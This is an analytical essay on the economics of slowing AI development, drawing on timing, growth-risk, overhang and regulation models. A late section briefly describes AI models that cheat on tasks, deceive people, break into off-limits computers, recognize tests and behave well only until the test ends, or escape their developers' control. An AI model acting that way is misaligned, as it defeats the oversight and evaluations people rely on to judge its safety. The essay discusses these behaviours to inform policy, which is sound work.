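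The two papers differ mainly in whom they count. People who might live in a billion years can wait a little longer for their civilization to begin, but people alive now may die before the technology arrives. The 2003 paper said that someone who cares only about existing people should put more emphasis on speed. Bostrom writes in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he wouldn't call this focus on existing people correct or endorse it overall, but that it might be part of a more complete morality.

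Even a little concern for future people makes the best delay much longer. Another commenter there reran the basic model for people who would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to protect later generations. With a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years before launch instead of eight months. The risk at launch would fall from 19 to 6 percent, and they could still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

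### Killing 97 percent of people

A footnote in the 2026 paper allows the risk to be read as the expected share of people who die. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* applies this reading to a hypothetical case in which killing 97 percent of humanity would let the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years. The average person would then get 42 years, slightly more than the present 40, so the killing would be justified under the simple rule, though nearly everyone would find it monstrous.

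The commenter argues that launching AI with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is worse than the massacre, because survivors of the massacre could have children and rebuild, but a failed launch would leave nobody. So anyone who rejects the massacre and cares at all about future generations should reject the launch too.

Bostrom replies that the rule shows only when life expectancy rises, and that calling a 97 percent risk "acceptable" would be misleading. He adds that there may be a moral difference between setting out to kill people and allowing technology to advance. A lottery also leaves some people dead and others with very long lives, while a launch gives everyone the same result.

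The first reply is fair, but the commenter points out that the timing models also involve accepting large risks. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the launch in the basic model comes when the risk is still 32 percent. The distinction between killing people and allowing them to die is also weak here, since a company that launched such a system would be knowingly risking killing everyone.

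The thought experiment is less useful for small risks. Most people would also refuse to kill 1 percent of humanity to give everyone else very long lives, yet they accept drugs and surgery that kill a small share of patients. They may see a difference because patients, unlike the victims of a massacre, agree to take the risk for their own benefit.

### Consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues that the surgery comparison leaves out consent. A heart patient can refuse an operation, but a failed launch would also kill the people who objected to it. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first.

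In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom answers a similar complaint by saying that his analysis can inform whoever makes the decision, just as a patient can study the risks of an operation before deciding whether to have it. This is a good defense of doing the calculation, but it doesn't settle who should decide, and the companies building AI haven't asked the public to vote on it.

Häggström also complains that the models measure well-being and mostly leave out what people want. He predicts that the average person would refuse even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, and a dying person might answer differently from a healthy one. But many people want humanity to continue after their own deaths, and a model that leaves out this wish doesn't fully represent their interests.

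His other complaint is that the paper encourages a bold conclusion, then retreats to a modest one when challenged. The paper repeatedly says that it considers only existing people, but it also calls surgery the "appropriate analogy" for superintelligence without that condition. A policymaker who read only the summary could easily take the paper as a general case for speed.

### Longer lives without superintelligence

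The argument for hurrying is much weaker if people can live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom gives an example in which we become confident that medicine will slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. People could then wait 50 years for safer AI with about the same risk of dying as they now face in less than 10 years.

Some commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* object that the paper tests this possibility without estimating how likely it is. They also mention cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If it worked, people who died during a delay might still benefit from AI. Bostrom agrees that progress in cryonics or anti-aging medicine would justify a longer delay. He thinks existing preservation methods may already be good enough, but almost nobody uses them. He also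 notes that anti-aging research has been slow. AI short of superintelligence might speed up that research, which he counts as another reason to pause late.

### How much a slowdown would delay cures

Deaths during a delay count against it only if more advanced AI would have prevented them. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. But his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the US or European regulatory process. A drug that entered the process at the end of 2026 would reach patients around 2034. Curing most major diseases in five years would require the right drugs to be in trials already, or regulators to approve new ones much faster.

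Long trials don't necessarily make a delay less harmful. If scientists discover a drug one year later and testing takes eight years either way, patients still get it one year later. A delay does less harm if existing models can already suggest more promising drugs than hospitals can test, because the drugs from a better model would mostly have to wait for testing. Amodei warns that AI will "jam or overload" the approval system unless governments reform it.

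More advanced AI might also shorten clinical trials. Amodei suggests that AI could predict whether a drug is toxic, choose better doses and reduce the number of patients a trial needs. If doing this well required frontier models, a slowdown would delay many drugs, including those discovered without AI.

Treatments for aging would be especially slow to test, because researchers might have to follow people for decades to see whether they lived longer. Amodei wants regulators to develop measurements that can stand in for long-term results, especially for aging. Bostrom expects AI systems just short of superintelligence won't reduce death rates quickly, since new treatments need trials and then have to reach people around the world. Those obstacles would also slow cures from superintelligence, but he assumes in his models that death rates drop as soon as it is launched.

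The medical benefits that matter most to this argument are still forecasts. Amodei writes about the largest ones mostly in the future tense and says nobody knows exactly how AI will speed up biomedical research. Medical gains from existing models are a weaker reason to oppose a slowdown, because doctors and drug companies could keep using those models during one.

If AI eventually halved the world's death rate, each year of delay would lead to about 31 million more deaths. A 0.4 percentage point increase in the risk of extinction would cause about the same number of expected deaths. Governments could offset some of this loss by approving drugs faster. Shortening the approval process by two years would make up for a two-year delay in discovering new drugs, though hasty approval could let more unsafe drugs through. But governments could also speed up approval without slowing AI, and patients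 would then get the drugs even sooner.

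## Whether going slower lowers the risk

A slowdown that costs little is still not worthwhile if it leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged. Some economists argue that slowing down could even raise that chance.

Whether going slower lowers the risk depends largely on whether the danger comes from having AI or from advancing it. **State risk** builds up the longer people stay at a given level of technology. Asteroids are a state risk, because the longer humanity goes without a way to deflect them, the more likely one is to hit. **Step risk** comes from each advance to a new level. Bostrom appears to have introduced the distinction in his book *Superintelligence*, according to EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*.

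Suppose developers will build ten more generations of AI models, over either five years or ten. If having powerful AI in the world creates a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year, the total risk is 4.9 percent over five years and 9.6 percent over ten, so going at half the speed roughly doubles it. If the risk instead comes only from creating each new generation, and each has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total is 9.6 percent at either speed.

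The economist Li Gan combines the two kinds of danger in one formula. In simplified form, Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, writes:

total hazard = Σ (hazard per year at each level × years spent there) + Σ (risk of each step)

Slowing down increases the total risk from living with existing models, because people are exposed to them for longer, but it doesn't change the total risk from taking new steps in AI development. During a complete pause, people still face the hazard of the models they already have, and when work resumes, the remaining steps are as dangerous as before. Without useful safety research, a slowdown therefore only adds danger unless it lasts forever.

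### What the extra time has to buy

Slowing down can lower the total hazard if researchers use the time to make AI safer. Suppose both dangers in the example are real, so that each year adds 1 percentage point of hazard and each new generation adds another. Safety research removes a fixed share of all the remaining danger each year, and the danger ends after the tenth generation. The table shows the total hazard in percentage points.

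| Danger removed each year | Ten generations in five years | Ten generations in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 20.0 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 13.0 |
| 13% | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| 20% | 10.1 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 8.3 | 6.5 |

The slower path is safer only if research removes more than about 13 percent of the danger each year. Any progress would make it safer if all the danger came from steps, but no rate of progress would if all the danger came from time spent with powerful AI.

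The example assumes that safety improves with time. If researchers learn mainly by studying more capable models, a slower schedule gives them less to learn from each year, and much of the advantage of going slower disappears. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) is mainly about waiting to learn how dangerous a technology is, but it also models the opposite possibility, in which people can fix the dangers over time but fixing them gets harder as the technology scales up. Going slowly then gives people more time and keeps the technology at a scale where fixes are easier.

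Slowing down can also lower the risk if yearly danger rises more than proportionally with speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, describe this with an exponent, ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly danger from new steps by 2^ζ but halves the number of years those steps take, so the total danger changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). The total doubles if ζ is 2, stays the same if ζ is 1, and falls by 29 percent if ζ is 0.5.

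For AI, ζ might be above 1 because several launches at once could overwhelm evaluators, or because a near miss with one model would come too late to warn the developers of the next. But some precautions cover many experiments at the same cost. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater to catch pandemics early, which works just as well when many biology labs are active. Safety equipment, by contrast, has to be bought for every lab.

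When both kinds of danger exist and ζ is 2, some intermediate speed is safest. Let *v* be speed relative to today's, *s* the yearly state hazard and *k* the yearly step hazard at today's speed. The danger of passing through each level is then proportional to

*s*/*v* + *k* × *v*

which is smallest when *v* = √(*s*/*k*). If *s* is 0.1 percent and *k* is 1 percent, the safest speed is about a third of today's, and slowing to it cuts the total danger by 43 percent. If the two numbers are the other way round, the safest speed is about three times today's. People who agree on this whole model could therefore disagree completely about whether to slow down.

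### Growing out of danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the best-known case that growth lowers existential risk. They first assume that the hazard depends only on the level of technology. If no future technology ever brings the hazard close to zero, a catastrophe will eventually happen however fast the economy grows. If one does, reaching it faster means spending less time in danger, even if the hazard rises on the way.

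Stagnation carries risk in this model because even a small constant hazard accumulates. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe reaches 50 percent after about 700 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and with enough repetitions, one would eventually end in catastrophe.

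They then explain why the hazard might eventually fall. In their fuller model, society can consume everything it is able to produce, or give up part of it for safety:

hazard = constant × *A*^α × *x*^β

Here *A* is the level of technology, which also sets how much society can consume, and *x* is the share of that amount it consumes. The exponents α and β describe how strongly the hazard responds to *A* and *x*. In the illustration, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling *A* doubles the hazard and halving *x* cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubles its technology and spends the whole gain on safety therefore consumes as much as before and halves the hazard.

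A poor society does not give up consumption for safety, because it needs the consumption. As people get richer, they value survival more relative to extra consumption, as in Jones's AI models, so they give up a larger share for safety. The hazard therefore rises while society is poor and falls once it is rich. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve and use it to describe pollution, which gets worse as countries industrialize and better once they can afford to clean up. On this view, humanity may be in a temporary "time of perils," able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to pay for much safety.

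In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if gamma is above 1. If gamma is exactly 1, the hazard eventually halves each time the elapsed time doubles, which is so slow that the total hazard still grows without limit. Using an earlier version of the theory, Aschenbrenner found in 2020 that a catastrophe may be unavoidable if danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and returns to research diminish rapidly.

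Trammell and Aschenbrenner also simulate a world with growth of 2 percent and a hazard that is about 0.1 percent a year today and peaks in roughly 25 years. In that world, humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65 percent. Jumping ahead ten years, by making technology 22 percent more advanced, raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, standing still for a year would lower it by less than 0.1 points. So even if a year-long pause in AI stopped all other technology too, it would raise humanity's chance of survival if it reduced AI risk by slightly more than a tenth of a percentage point.

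### Whether AI fits the theory

Some readers have taken the paper as an argument against slowing AI. Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* ends by warning that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all." It gives the example of a safe ten-step route to AI and argues that completing it in five years is less dangerous than taking twenty. That is true of state risk, but the ten steps might be just as dangerous at either speed, and twenty years would give researchers more time to prepare for them.

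Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their result isn't an argument against regulating risky technologies, since much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from bringing strict regulation sooner. The result also applies only when everything speeds up at once. In their counterexample, safety improves at a pace that doesn't depend on technology, while technology makes the world more dangerous. Humanity might survive if technology advances slowly enough, but speeding it up makes catastrophe certain. Many people who want to slow AI think the real world is like this.

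In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and "may easily be high." Below that rate, faster growth raises consumption and lowers risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, concludes from this version that people should express caution by steering rather than braking. But it also quotes the paper's explanation that faster growth adds to step risk if danger rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments. In that case, the safest speed is still above zero when there is any state risk, but it can be well below today's speed, as in the example where it is a third as fast.

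AI may not follow the curve. According to a forum *Summary* of his paper, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the 2020 version tied risk to consumption, although technology seems to drive the worst dangers. The 2024 version meets this objection by making risk depend directly on technology, but it still assumes that technology makes people richer as it makes the world more dangerous. If weak links hold back economic growth while AI becomes able to cause a catastrophe, the danger will arrive before most of the wealth that is supposed to pay for safety.

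The hazard also falls too slowly to match the timescales on which people worry about AI. With the numbers in the 2024 illustration, it eventually falls by about 0.4 percent a year, so halving it takes more than 170 years. A commenter on an earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, asked why its graphs covered hundreds of years when people usually discuss AI risk over 20 to 100. Hubinger and Amodei are worried about the next ten years. Fast growth from AI could make the hazard fall sooner, but only if people controlled the AI well enough to benefit from that growth.

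People would also need to control the economy to spend money on safety. Growiec and Prettner point out that this kind of model describes an economy that humans still run. If an AI ran it, and developers had fixed the AI's goals before anyone realized that growth was raising the danger, the AI might never spend enough on safety.

Even a lab under human control might not shift resources toward safety as it grows. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) finds that growth can push a lab toward serving customers instead. Its model assumes that each extra unit of service stays equally valuable and that the danger ends once AI has finished its rapid rise, which leaves little for later safety research to protect. If extra services lose value as people get richer, growth makes safety more valuable relative to those services, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue.

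These doubts are mostly about growth in general, but people can choose which technologies to slow. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the politician and economist Andrew Leigh describes extinction risk as a contest between dangerous capabilities and the ability to defend against them. Because markets reward capability more than defense, he concludes that the problem is the mix of innovation rather than innovation itself. Slowing frontier AI while vaccine research and software security continue could therefore lower the risk, even if slowing all three would raise it. The argument is weaker if progress on those defenses depends on frontier AI.

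### Stopping once people are rich

Jones (2016) had used the same idea about wealth to justify slower growth. *Life and Growth* considers technologies that save or threaten lives, and finds that the value of life may rise faster than consumption, so the best growth rate can be far below what is possible, sometimes zero.

In one of Jones's models, which resembles Russian roulette, each new idea raises consumption but has a small chance of killing everyone. Suppose an idea adds 1 percent to consumption and carries a 0.05 percent risk. With gamma at 2 and the value of life from his AI model, people should stop developing new ideas once they are three times as rich as today. By then they will have taken a total risk of about 5 percent, whether they got there in 11 years at 10 percent growth or in 55 years at 2 percent.

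Jones agrees with Trammell and Aschenbrenner that richer people want more safety, but they disagree about what happens if technology stops advancing. In the roulette model, all the danger comes from new steps in technology, so a society that stops is safe. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simpler models, the danger comes from existing technology, so a society that stops remains in danger forever. Neither view gives much reason to slow down temporarily, because the speed of the early steps makes no difference in the roulette model and slowing down adds danger in the simpler models. The case for pacing depends on the third possibility, that later steps become safer simply because time has passed.

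### Waiting while other dangers remain

A 2021 model by Damon Binder, whose central condition Gan also uses, weighs that possibility against the danger of waiting. Superintelligence might cause a catastrophe when people deploy it, but if it works, it protects them from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and everything else. Let *r* be the chance that deployment ends in catastrophe and λ the yearly hazard from the other dangers. Waiting another year improves the odds of survival, roughly, as long as

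yearly fall in *r* > λ × (1 − *r*)

Bostrom's rule for when to launch has the same form, with the ordinary death rate in place of λ. If *r* starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, and λ is 0.1 percent, people should wait about 29 years, until *r* is close to 1 percent. With Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent, they should wait about five months. (His full model gives eight months because it also counts the time people live while they wait.) The answers of 29 years and five months differ only because the loss is the end of humanity in the first calculation and the death of any person now alive in the second.

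Someone who faces more danger than humanity as a whole does will want to deploy AI sooner. A government that thinks it has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed each year would deploy after about eight years, when *r* would still be almost 9 percent. This is a reason to reduce tension between nuclear powers, even if the only goal is to make AI safer.

If *r* never fell, people following the rule would deploy immediately at any risk short of certain catastrophe, because a constant λ would eventually kill everyone anyway. This conclusion depends on the assumption that only superintelligence can reduce the other dangers. Better vaccines, arms control or weaker AI might also reduce them, and each would justify a longer wait.

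### Overhang

Another objection to slowing down is that AI might jump ahead once the slowdown ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as the extent to which leading labs could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by training with more computing power. The computing power used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If the computing power available for training kept growing at that rate during a two-year pause, developers would have 16 times as much at the end. Algorithms could also improve during the pause if researchers kept working on them.

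*Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that people who raise this objection often don't say whether an overhang makes a pause harmful or merely less helpful. In the earlier example, building ten generations in five years, with safety research that removes 20 percent of the danger each year, carries 10.1 points of hazard. If developers first pause for five years and safety research continues at the same rate, the total falls to 6.7 points. If an overhang then lets them build the ten generations in half the time, the total is 6.8, so in this example the overhang makes the pause only slightly less helpful.

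But if the faster pace also makes each step twice as dangerous, as it would with ζ at 2, the total is 9.6 points, and the overhang cancels most of the pause's benefit. A pause can raise the risk even without an overhang. If researchers had only old models to study and removed just 5 percent of the danger a year during the pause, the total would be 12.3 points, which is higher than with no pause.

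The overhang may be less than 16-fold. Chipmakers expand because AI companies buy their chips, and a long pause would reduce those purchases. The size of a training run also depends on how much a company is willing to risk on it, so cheaper chips don't automatically lead to a run 16 times as large.

Extra computing power could even help safety. Gan considers a lab whose computing power quadruples in a year. After a year's delay, the lab can follow its original schedule using an eighth of its computing power for capability research instead of half, which leaves the rest for safety. Somebody would have to stop the lab from using all of it to catch up. The speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo study would prevent that, because it caps how much a technology can scale up in each period, whatever hardware is available. The overhang objection is therefore much stronger against a ban that ends on a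 fixed date than against continued pacing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reject the objection altogether. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, they argue that building AI as early as possible does nothing to solve alignment, which takes a long series of steps that people can't do all at once. They add that Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast, then rushed to build much more hardware. That criticism of Altman is fair, but a jump in capabilities after a pause could still be dangerous.

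### What evidence would help

The timing of incidents could help developers tell state risk from step risk. If a model keeps causing serious trouble at the same rate for as long as it is in use, most of the danger comes from having it, whereas if the trouble comes mainly during training or the first weeks of use, most of it comes from the step. Incidents that happen because people find new uses for an old model would count as state risk, and a pause would not prevent them.

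The most important thing to measure is how fast safety improves while capability stays fixed. A company could have researchers work on one model for a year and measure how much less often it deceives its users or breaks its rules. If these failures became much rarer, and the same methods then worked on a stronger model, that would be good evidence for slowing down. If researchers made progress only when they got a newer model, it would be better to keep advancing in small steps, with time to study each one.

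Evaluators could test whether rushing adds danger by giving two teams different amounts of time with the same model and comparing what each team misses. They could also check whether teams miss more when several companies release models in the same month.

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model is a small test of overhang. If the model after that is just as late, the company has only shifted its schedule. If it arrives on the original date, the company has caught up, and a longer pause might lead to a larger jump.

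The theory that wealth brings safety can also be tested, because AI companies' revenue has grown quickly. If they spend a rising share of it on safety, and governments spend more too, the Kuznets curve becomes more believable. If that share stays flat while models become more dangerous, growth isn't producing the response that Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument depends on.

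## Delay in order to learn about the danger

Slowing down can be worthwhile even if nobody does safety research in the meantime. When a mistake can't be undone, it helps to find out how dangerous a technology is before committing to it.

### The value of waiting

Suppose a country can adopt a new technology now or one period later, and can't give it up afterwards. Adopting it now brings a gain of 10 in the first period. In the second period the technology brings a gain of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 500 if it is dangerous, and the chance that it is dangerous is 10 percent. The expected payoff from adopting now is

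10 + 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 50

If the country must either adopt now or never adopt, it should adopt now. But suppose scientists will know by the second period whether the technology is dangerous. A country that waits loses the first 10, adopts only if the technology turns out to be safe, and can expect 0.9 × 100, or 90. That is 40 more than it can expect from adopting now, even though the technology is just as dangerous as before.

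Economists call the chance to decide later a real option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies the idea to companies adopting AI. Its general rule is that a firm should require more than a positive expected return before it makes an investment it can't reverse. In the example, adopting now has to be worth more than 90.

If the country could drop the technology as soon as it learned the truth, adopting now would bring 100 and waiting would only waste time. Waiting also loses its value if the country learns little in the meantime. If scientists have a chance *q* of recognizing a dangerous technology, waiting is worth 40 + 50*q*, which is more than 50 only if *q* is above 20 percent. Waiting also helps only if the country is willing to act on bad news.

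Deaths caused by delayed cures are also irreversible. In the example, they would be part of the 10 that the country gives up.

### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw that eventually causes a disaster. When that happens, some of the sectors that switched can't switch back, and they suffer damage that grows with the technology's capabilities. A sector should switch when

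extra output this year > chance of disaster this year × chance of getting stuck × loss from being stuck

Every year without a disaster makes the flaw less likely, so adoption should start slowly and speed up over time. It should begin in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and then spread to others.

In their numerical example, the new technology has a 20 percent chance of a flaw, which takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster. Half of the sectors using the new technology then cannot switch back, and they suffer yearly damage of one to five times their output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year, and the discount rate is 4 percent. The table shows the share of the economy that should have switched, according to their formula, if the new technology improves by 2.6 or 3.8 percent a year.

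| Years without a disaster | Chance of a flaw | Share switched, 2.6% growth | Share switched, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The technology that improves faster starts to spread sooner, because it soon outproduces the old one, but it takes longer to reach the whole economy. Its damage also grows faster. For a sector at the top of the damage range, being stuck with the technology costs 286 times the sector's present yearly output if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and 2,000 times if it improves by 3.8 percent. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses a smaller share of them.

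This argument is surprising for people who think AI will transform the economy, but it relies on some special assumptions. The figure of 2,000 is so large because growth of 3.8 percent is just below the discount rate of 4 percent. The model breaks down if growth exceeds the discount rate, so it can't represent the 10 to 15 percent growth that Amodei expects. It also sets gamma at zero, which means an extra dollar is worth as much to the rich as to the poor. With a higher gamma, losses of goods in a much richer future would count for less, and the extra caution might shrink. If the damage is smaller than what a sector produces with the new technology, the result reverses, and faster growth calls for faster adoption.

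The decades in the table also depend on how long flaws stay hidden. If flaws were discovered after two years on average instead of 20, both technologies should reach the whole economy within 13 years.

Private firms switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, the technology would do damage of 4, but firms count only 2 of it. As a result, they finish switching after about 30 years instead of 43 with the slower technology, and after about 40 years instead of 59 with the faster one. Firms may also switch in the wrong order. Social media companies, for example, might profit from AI that spreads disinformation, even if it is disastrous for democracy. A government could tax each sector for the harm it ignores, or keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

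### When only use reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, no matter how few sectors use the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only when the technology is in use, so delaying adoption also delays learning about them.

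Suppose a technology brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods but does damage of 40 per period if it is harmful. Ignoring discounting, and leaving aside what people learn from using it, the technology is worth using only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. If the chance is 30 percent, using it for one period loses 2 on average. But if using it everywhere reveals whether it is harmful, and people can stop if it is, they have a 70 percent chance of gaining 10 in the second period, which is worth 7. The total is 5, so people should adopt the technology in order to learn about it, despite the expected loss in the first period. If a lab could find the answer instead, people could wait and get the 7 without losing the 2.

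Now suppose people can't stop using the technology once they adopt it, and the chance that it is harmful is 20 percent. Adopting it everywhere immediately is worth 4 over the two periods. If lab research will show whether it is harmful, waiting is worth 8. If people can learn this only by using the technology, and the chance of discovering harm equals the share of the economy that uses it, waiting is worth 2. The best plan is then to start with two-thirds of the economy, which is worth about 4.7. People who agree about the danger and its permanence can therefore disagree about whether to wait if they expect the evidence to come from different sources.

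Gans gives a good reason to doubt that labs are enough. Labs can study a product's direct effects but may miss what happens when millions of people change their behavior in response to it. In an essay for Business & Finance, he mentions leaded gasoline, which poisoned people, and Freon, which damaged the ozone layer. Testing one refrigerator would not have revealed the damage to the ozone layer, but learning through use meant that both products did harm for decades before governments banned them.

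People may be able to learn most of what they need to know from a small trial, at much lower cost. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies beta tests, in which a developer releases an AI system to a limited group. In the paper's model, people learn the most from the first users. Under one plausible setting, a test with a tenth of the users needed for certainty has a 32 percent chance of revealing the harm, and one with a hundredth has a 10 percent chance.

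Without regulation, developers skip the test or release the system to too many people, partly because they bear little of the harm and partly because they are too optimistic. Making them pay for the damage solves the first problem but not the second, because optimistic developers expect to cause little damage. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators limit the number of users in a compulsory test, then approve the system or withdraw it. In their 2023 version, neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough, and the best practical policy combined testing with liability. Both versions support compulsory tests, but the change is a reason to be cautious about the ranking of the other measures.

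In their 2026 model, testing has no value if a release can't be reversed, so regulators should simply allow the system or ban it. This conclusion is too strong, because the model represents irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, and someone who ignores the future has no use for information. A small permanent release can still show whether a larger one would be a mistake, as it does in Gans's model.

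AI companies already run tests of this kind. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model, to learn about possible risks before releasing it more widely. Altman has said that the only way to deal with AI's risks is to "ship product and learn." A beta test also lets a company ship and learn, but without experimenting on most people.

### A speed limit that responds to evidence

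In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, people learn both by scaling up a technology and by waiting at the same scale. Some side effects appear only after the technology has stayed at a high enough scale for long enough. The model also assumes that scaling up is irreversible, and that a regulator has to control a firm that cares more about the gains than society does, or less about the harm.

The speed limit they recommend is adaptive, so the cap on scaling up in each period depends on what the regulator has learned so far. For example, a regulator might cap this year's training runs at twice today's size. If evaluations went well, it could raise the cap to four times today's size next year, and if they went badly, it could leave the cap unchanged. The firm pays nothing below the cap but faces an unlimited penalty for exceeding it. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it ran the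 technology itself with the information it has.

Their first theorem is that no other policy has a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm is learning and however much it likes risk. In the worst case, the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't, and society does no worse than under the regulator's own plan. If the firm knows more, it may choose to go slower than the limit. Because the firm is more eager to scale up than society is, anything that makes it hold back is a good reason for society to hold back too.

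The second theorem is about whether the regulator will keep to its policy. Suppose a government threatens to ban AI training for ten years after any accident. After a minor accident, a shorter ban might be better for everyone, and companies that expect the government to relent won't take the threat seriously. A policy is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where another policy would do at least as well in every case and better in some. When the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that is time-consistent and gives the best guarantee.

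This is a stronger case for continued pacing than for a pause whose end date is fixed regardless of what people learn during it. But the theorems assume that there is only one firm, so rivals can't overtake it, and that it knows at least as much as the regulator. They also assume that the regulator wants what is best for society, can observe how far the firm has scaled up, and can punish it without limit. In practice, a government can measure the size of a training run more easily than the resulting capabilities, so a company might stay under a cap on computing power while better algorithms made its models more capable than the cap was meant to allow.

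The guarantee is also limited by what the regulator knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), recommends a fixed tax and a hard quota on risky experiments. It warns that regulators often can't know what an industry will learn, how quickly, or whether it can learn at all. A speed limit prevents the company from going faster than the regulator would, but a regulator that can't tell a safe AI from a deadly one may still choose badly.

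### Which dangers AI will reveal in time

Some dangers are easy to discover because weaker systems cause smaller versions of them. Current models cheat on tasks, deceive people and help with cyberattacks. If an agent breaks into an off-limits computer in one of every 1,000 tasks, a trial of 3,000 tasks has a 95 percent chance of catching it at least once. The Hugging Face incident was a warning of this sort. For these dangers, limited releases would teach people more than a long wait without any releases.

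Rare catastrophes are much harder to learn about from experience. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a six-month pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems haven't caused significant harm and have taught people a great deal. Those lessons are real, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction, and the lack of harm so far is weak evidence about the risk of one. Suppose someone starts out thinking AI is equally likely to carry a 1 percent annual risk of extinction or no risk. After five years without a catastrophe, they should still think there is a 49 percent chance that the risk is 1 percent a year.

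A takeover may also come without warning if AI systems can succeed at it only above some level of capability. Tests on weaker systems would show that they couldn't take over, but not whether they would try once they were able to. And a model that recognizes a test may behave well until the test is over. If a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, passing a test that catches 80 percent of dangerous models lowers that chance to about 2 percent. If the test catches only 10 percent of them because they usually recognize it, passing lowers the chance only to about 9 percent.

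Even weak tests can justify a delay. Suppose an AI offers only faster growth and has a 4 percent chance of killing everyone. In Jones's adoption model with a gamma of 2, waiting a year is worthwhile if it gives people at least a 3 percent chance of recognizing a deadly AI and refusing to adopt it. If the AI also halves mortality and the risk is 10 percent, the required chance is about 6.5 percent. But each further year has to bring new information, and repeating a test that models have learned to pass won't provide it. Pausing later, with stronger models to study, might teach people more, but as Gan points out, it would leave them less protected until then.

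Gradual changes pose the opposite problem, because evidence of the danger may appear only once AI is widely used. A society might not discover that it depends too heavily on AI until few people can still do the work themselves. Gans leaves concentration of power out of his analysis because he doubts that either labs or markets can teach regulators how to handle it. Anyone who gains enough power from AI may also be able to stop a government from acting on what it learns.

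Waiting is therefore most valuable before steps that nobody can take back. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, so a limited release often leaves room to correct a mistake. Once the company publishes the model's weights, it can't recall other people's copies. Training a system that might escape its developers' control is just as hard to undo, even if the company never meant to release it.

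## What a year of delay buys in a model of one AI lab

A government that wants to slow AI development needs a rule that companies can follow and inspectors can check. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, tentatively proposes four such rules.

The simplest option is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. The forecasting group sees this as a stopgap. Companies could still prepare training data to use afterwards, and engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

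A longer-lasting rule would set minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research. Inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish the code and results from the safety share. A company that secretly used that share to improve its models would pay for all of the work and give the benefits to its competitors. But researchers might avoid experiments on the company's most advanced code, because they would have to publish it.

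Governments could instead limit which models can help with AI research, for example by allowing only those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow progress most if AI had begun to improve itself quickly. It would also keep the newest model, which might be untrustworthy, from helping to build its successor.

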